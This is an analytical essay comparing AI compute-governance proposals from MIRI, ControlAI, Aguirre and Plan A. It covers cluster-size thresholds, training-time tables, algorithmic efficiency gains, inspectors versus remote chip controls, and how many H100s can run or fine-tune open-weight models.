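The rack is well below Aguirre's lower threshold if the governor measures 16-bit speed, since it would take six racks to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Three would be enough in 8-bit, and two in 4-bit. If the governor used the 4-bit speed with sparsity, a single rack would reach about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and need permission. Because Aguirre doesn't specify the format, the number of racks an owner could run without a governor might be anywhere from zero to five.

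Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision would take 556 racks. That is still a large data centre, so the US reporting rule would have continued to apply only to very big companies.

The lower thresholds have changed more in practice. ControlAI's equals about 13 standard H100 servers but only a little over half of one NVL72 rack. MIRI's is less than a tenth of a rack, so an owner could keep at most six of the 72 GPUs outside a declared facility. Inspectors would be looking for a few trays of equipment, which are much easier to hide than a room full of servers. Anyone who orders a full rack exceeds both thresholds, so they can't start small and register later.

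### How dangerous smaller training runs are

The plans differ partly because their authors disagree about how much damage someone could do with a model well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues say they set their limits low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

They also worry that algorithms might improve suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another jump of that size would let 16 H100s do the work of 115, which is more than ControlAI's threshold, and it might come with little warning. The risk of such a jump seems a better argument for a wide safety margin than the average rate of progress, because regulators could plan for a steady decline in the computation needed.

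ControlAI doesn't explain its hardware threshold, so its reasons have to be inferred. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster at MIRI's threshold needs about five years to reach MIRI's training limit, and one at ControlAI's needs almost eight to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, where ControlAI would require a training licence. ControlAI apparently allows more chips because it allows larger training runs. Its higher chip threshold leaves no more room than MIRI's for someone to break the training rule in secret.

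Aguirre says his caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. That aim explains fairly well why the caps are so high. It explains the threshold of 1,000 H100s less well, since he could have kept the same caps and started the governor's checks at 100 H100s.

Alexander hopes Plan A can ignore small hardware for now. He writes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on "academic-grade hardware", a deal that works without trust becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. He thinks this is decades away if governments take some easy steps to slow progress. MIRI's threshold is about the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster, and MIRI would already have inspectors watching anything larger. MIRI doesn't consider clusters of that size dangerous yet either, but it is much less willing to rely on an estimate of how long that will last.

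### Remote control or inspectors

Aguirre's rule requires continuing permission because he expects chips to be controlled remotely. MIRI's rule requires declared facilities because Scher and colleagues don't think remote control is ready. They say today's chips probably have security flaws an owner could exploit. Unless the chips are destroyed, they see no feasible way to monitor them except by moving them to known sites.

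Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable government trying to cheat without getting caught. Weaker but possibly workable versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the following year, so they think the stronger controls would still take two to five years. They think adding the controls to existing chips could take one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

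Aguirre's first version, which relies partly on software updates, resembles the weaker controls in that estimate. He and MIRI may therefore agree about the technology but disagree about whether a weak version is good enough to start with. That probably depends on who is trying to cheat. A software update might stop a startup from exceeding its allowance but would be a poor defence against a government with its own chip engineers.

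Plan A combines inspectors with a remote switch. If the switch isn't ready in time, Alexander would accept cruder switches. ControlAI's compute licence doesn't mention remote controls and relies on owners to track their own hardware. This implies more trust in licensed companies than the other plans do, though ControlAI doesn't say so.

These assumptions explain the type of rule better than the threshold. Aguirre's threshold is more than 60 times higher than MIRI's, even though a remote governor could supervise thousands of small clusters more cheaply than inspectors could visit them, which would seem to favor a lower threshold. If remote control worked well, MIRI's rules could also let the owner of 64 H100s keep them at home, which would remove much of the objection to such a low threshold.

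### Training models or running them

MIRI's agreement mainly targets training because, according to Scher and colleagues, it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. As of August 2025, they also thought it wasn't obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If someone trained a model that was dangerous to run, they say, governments would also need more invasive measures to control its use.

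That assumption looks weaker now. Alexander reports that in 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable, an AI model, over concerns that people could use it for hacking and terrorism. Anthropic released it again after promising extra safeguards. The concern was misuse by people rather than an AI that builds better AI, but the ban shows that a government may want to restrict a model after it has been trained. If a treaty were signed today, models like Claude Fable would already exist, and MIRI's limits on training would not restrict them.

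Aguirre limits running as well as training, so his plan covers several models working together, which a training limit would miss. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available models and got better results than GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chatbot answers. The combination also cost less to run, and none of the six had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Aguirre's definition would count the computation of all six towards one total, but that total would be far less than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so his cap wouldn't stop the combination either.

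ControlAI's brief is less clear about what it targets. A data centre above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a licence even if it only ran finished models, yet ControlAI describes the purpose as preventing unregulated AI development. The simplest reading is that ControlAI wants to control training and would license all large sites because any of them could be used for it.

### Treaties and national laws

Biden's order applied in the United States, and ControlAI's brief describes a national regulator. MIRI's agreement and Plan A are deals between rival governments. Aguirre proposes starting with US rules, which would then become an international agreement.

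Scher and colleagues think a national law isn't enough. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Miotti and his colleagues at ControlAI also want an international deal, but their licence could start in one country, where the government would at least learn who has the hardware.

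The difference between a treaty and national regulation may also explain how precisely each plan defines its number. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical limits to avoid arguments over wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. MIRI gives an exact speed for an H100-equivalent and a formula for comparing number formats. ControlAI gives only a round figure, perhaps because a national regulator could fill in the details later. Neither group gives this explanation, and MIRI accepts that its figures might end up outside the main treaty.

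The choice affects who can change the number. The Commerce Department could revise the US order's definition alone, while a lasting change to MIRI's requires China's consent. China would have good reason to insist on this, because Washington might otherwise one day set the threshold just above what American companies needed and just below what Chinese companies had.

Owners would still deal with the treaty mostly through national law. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to implement it, and the Commerce Department wrote rules for American companies. Similarly, the hospital with 64 H100s would probably deal with American officials, though foreign inspectors might accompany them.

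National rules are easier to adopt and abandon than international agreements. Biden's order lasted about 15 months, whereas a country would need a year to leave MIRI's agreement and would lose all its covered clusters.

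## What can be trained or run below each threshold

A cluster threshold protects a training cap only if the forbidden run would take impractically long on the largest cluster that escapes the rule.

### Training times at each threshold

The times below assume 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. Training in 8-bit would halve them.

| Cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
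| 16 H100s (MIRI) | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (ControlAI) | 231 days | 6.3 years | 63 years | 634 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Aguirre's lower threshold) | 23 days | 231 days | 6.3 years | 63 years |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s (US order, Aguirre's inference cap) | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |

Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will train a leading model for more than a year. If training runs stay within that limit, MIRI's threshold supports its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and ControlAI's threshold supports its training licence, which starts at 10²⁵ FLOP.

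Aguirre's lower threshold supports his ban on training at 10²⁷ FLOP but not his requirement that developers register at 10²⁵. A cluster small enough to need no permission from the governor would take 63 years to reach the ban, but it would reach the registration threshold in 231 days, or 116 days in 8-bit. A developer could therefore train a model about the size of GPT-4 without registering it and without the governor detecting it. To protect registration as effectively as ControlAI protects its licence, Aguirre would have to start the governor's checks at about 100 H100s.

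His inference cap does very little to support the training ban, because a cluster that can run a model at 10²⁰ FLOP/s can also do a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in under eight months. The governor would have to stop that run. If it failed, inspectors would still have a good chance of finding the site, since 100,000 chips are hard to hide.

Plan A does not cap training FLOP. Its median estimate for hidden chips is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If a government could link them, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 16 days.

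Narrow scientific tools can be trained well within the thresholds. In a year, 16 H100s can perform 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, at least two and a half times the compute used to train AlphaFold 2. A lab under MIRI's agreement would need approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, but it wouldn't need a bigger cluster to train a model like AlphaFold 2. A cluster at Aguirre's lower threshold can perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, about four times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

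### How fast the thresholds would have to fall

These times become less reassuring as algorithms improve. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency rises:

threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)ᵗ

Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year. To offset that, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and 0.6 of an H100 after three.

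Newer estimates are mostly higher, and MIRI itself has noted that recent data seem to show a much faster trend. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed many tests on a single scale of ability to compare models from different years, even if they had taken different tests. They estimate a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the 16-chip threshold would fall below three chips within a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the yearly gain as several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, though the evidence is uncertain. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

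| Yearly gain | MIRI's 16 chips after one year | Years until 16 chips become one | Years until 101 become one (ControlAI) | Years until 1,011 become one (Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A higher starting threshold adds little time. Aguirre's threshold is 63 times MIRI's, but with a sixfold annual gain it would fall to a single chip only about two years later than MIRI's. It would also allow more capable models in the meantime.

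The 60-fold figure comes from Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), which measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. That seems the right measure for a hidden cluster whose owner is trying to copy the leaders. But the estimate is sensitive to a few unusual models. At three of the ability levels without those models, the gain was 16- to 26-fold a year, which one commenter considered reasonable or slightly high. The data also leave out many proprietary models because nobody outside the companies knows how much computation they took, and Scher expects this omission to make the estimate too low.

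### Why small clusters may gain less

A developer with 16 chips may not benefit from all of this progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. His example is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. He uses invented numbers in which it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

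If real techniques behave like this, a yearly gain measured on the largest models would overstate what owners of small clusters can do. MIRI could then lower its threshold more slowly than the table suggests.

Davidson thinks the effect is small for AI companies. In another invented example, a company that measures a threefold yearly gain would have measured about 2.5-fold if it had kept its training runs the same size. But the runs in his example differ in size by a factor of three, while MIRI's agreement would cut training runs from around 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ or less, so the effect could be much larger.

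Other techniques work at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that developers can use them to improve models without crossing a compute threshold. It cites DeepSeek-V3, whose developers got close to the frontier despite limits on their hardware. Under a halt, owners of small clusters could also distill today's models, which would still be available.

MIRI's threefold assumption may therefore be about right for small clusters even if it is too low for large ones. But Davidson's numbers are made up, so we can't tell from them how big the difference is, and relying on that difference in a treaty would be risky.

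### Anthropic's disclosure and the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP

Anthropic's recent figures give some idea of how much a training cap would restrict. Kaplan reported that most of the year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to backslashN, this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and many of the models took considerably less. Kaplan published the figures in response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that AI companies slow down at agreed levels of pretraining loss.

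David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP as too low. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, which is at least ten times Anthropic's figure for most of its models.

Both can be right if the largest Claude models took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Vladimir Nesov suggested in reply to backslashN. His working figure for Claude Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that a bigger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If his estimates are right, Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every Claude model released in 2026 and would first stop one in 2027.

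Even then, the cap might not limit capabilities for long. Nesov estimates that techniques introduced in 2026 cut the required computation to about a third, so a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that hit the cap could wait for the next improvement and then legally train a similarly capable model.

Aguirre's broader count includes all the computation that shaped a model, so it would make the cap somewhat tighter. If a company used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on the answers of a larger one that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total would be 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still legal.

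Experiments could make a much bigger difference. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 128,000 chips for capabilities research. If those are H100s running at 50% utilisation, they perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, twice the cap. Aguirre would apparently count experiments when software chooses between the results, so the same cap would restrict companies more as they hand more of their research to AI.

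Anthropic's figures are also a problem for Plan A, which would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. One commenter on backslashN's post concludes that the pause couldn't last as long as Plan A projects, because frontier models take less computation than people thought and better algorithms seem easier to find.

The second reason is more serious for a hidden project of the expected size. With 1.5 million chips, such a project could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 37 hours, so training one model is not its main difficulty. The lower training figure matters more for smaller projects, such as a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months.

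### Running open-weight models on a few chips

A developer doesn't need to train anything to have a capable AI system. The main requirement for running a downloaded open-weight model is enough memory to hold the weights:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of a single H100. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs 671 gigabytes at 8 bits, or nine H100s. Barnett puts the top open models in 2026 at about 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 H100s.

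| Model | Fewest H100s that hold one copy | Copies on 16 H100s | Copies on 101 | Copies on 1,011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, 4-bit | 1 | 16 | 101 | 1,011 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | 9 | 1 | 11 | 112 |
| A model of 1,000 GB | 13 | 1 | 7 | 77 |

These chip counts are minimums, because an operator also needs memory for the text the model is processing, and more of it if many people use the model at once. Even so, an owner below the strictest cluster threshold could run one of the best open models without being required to have the chips inspected. Three RTX 5090 gaming cards, with 96 gigabytes of memory in total, would probably be enough for gpt-oss-120B.

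MIRI accepts this because it doesn't consider existing models dangerous in the relevant sense. ControlAI's regulator would have trouble detecting a banned model running on someone's gaming GPUs.

Aguirre's inference cap doesn't help either, because 16 H100s run at less than a six-thousandth of its 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit. The cap would allow more than 7,700 copies of a 1,000-gigabyte model to work together on one problem. It could stop a company from running one enormous system, which is closer to what Aguirre fears, but it wouldn't stop someone from misusing a downloaded model. The cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in his earlier draft would have been low enough, because 13 H100s exceed it, but enforcing it would have meant supervising clusters smaller than MIRI's threshold.

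### Training open-weight models further

An owner could also try to improve a downloaded model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports some of Kaplan's data, which suggest how much a developer can improve a model after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

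The companies may have spent far more computation on this than a small cluster can supply. Memory is another obstacle, because training stores extra numbers for every parameter. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so 16 H100s could fully retrain a model of up to 80 billion parameters, but not gpt-oss-120B. A developer can instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes only a little more memory than running the model. With that method, gpt-oss-120B would fit easily.

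MIRI's agreement would require approval for such training above 10²² FLOP and forbid it above 10²³, but even the lower threshold allows a lot of training. With 10²² FLOP, a developer could train an 80-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion tokens, or roughly 16 billion words. This would take 15 days on 16 H100s, and the developer wouldn't have to tell anyone.

MIRI could lower both limits, but inspectors would enforce the new limits only at declared sites, so an owner with 16 chips at home would have as much computing power as before.

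Aguirre would add the new training to the original model's total, but his limits are so high that this rule hardly affects existing open models. gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a developer could double that total before having to register and could add almost 10²⁷ FLOP before breaking the ban. A cluster just below the governor's threshold could double the total in 116 days.

### Lower thresholds or less research

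The international agencies in MIRI's and Aguirre's plans could respond to better algorithms by lowering their limits. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, MIRI's agency would have to cut its cluster threshold by about 14% every month to keep up. The Director-General could lower it from 16 chips to 14 in the first month, but the United States and China would both have to approve each cut within 30 days. Even if they always did, the threshold would reach a single H100 in about 18 months. The lower of Aguirre's thresholds would take longer, but would still reach one chip in less than four years.

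A halt of several decades therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress. MIRI would ban research that makes general AI more capable, but exempt work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects, officials would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could report violations. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of illegal research.

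A limit on cluster size alone wouldn't stop algorithmic research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware needed to develop each. Researchers could still have developed half of them under a cap of eight H100s. However, among techniques that took significant resources, the amount required has doubled each year, so a cap might hold back future research more than it would have held back past research.

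Reducing the total computing power for research might work better. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress depends on both researchers and computing power:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the same researchers have a tenth of the computing power, progress slows to about 35% of its former speed, close to Kokotajlo's guess of a third. A sixfold yearly gain would become about 1.9-fold, and MIRI's threshold would fall to one chip in a little over four years.

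Barnett's and Tadepalli's results are compatible, because a company limited to eight H100s per experiment could still run thousands of experiments at once, and Tadepalli's model is about the total across experiments. MIRI's agreement would cut that total sharply, because inspectors would stop people from using declared chips for unapproved training. Aguirre's plan has no such limit, so a company with the governor's permission could run as many experiments as it could afford. But four years is still far short of decades, so MIRI would also need the ban on research.

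The ban has two weaknesses that no chip threshold can fix. Someone might develop a kind of AI that needs far less computation than today's models, and Scher and colleagues admit their agreement wouldn't be robust to that. AI systems may also do more of the research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the company's extra computing power, but that could still be a large contribution.

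Interviews and whistleblowers work best against teams. Someone working alone with a downloaded model to look for better algorithms would have no colleagues to report them. Open models may not yet be good enough at research for this to matter much. If they become good enough, governments would need controls on running them that cover owners of far fewer than 16 chips, since one H100 can run a model like gpt-oss-120B.
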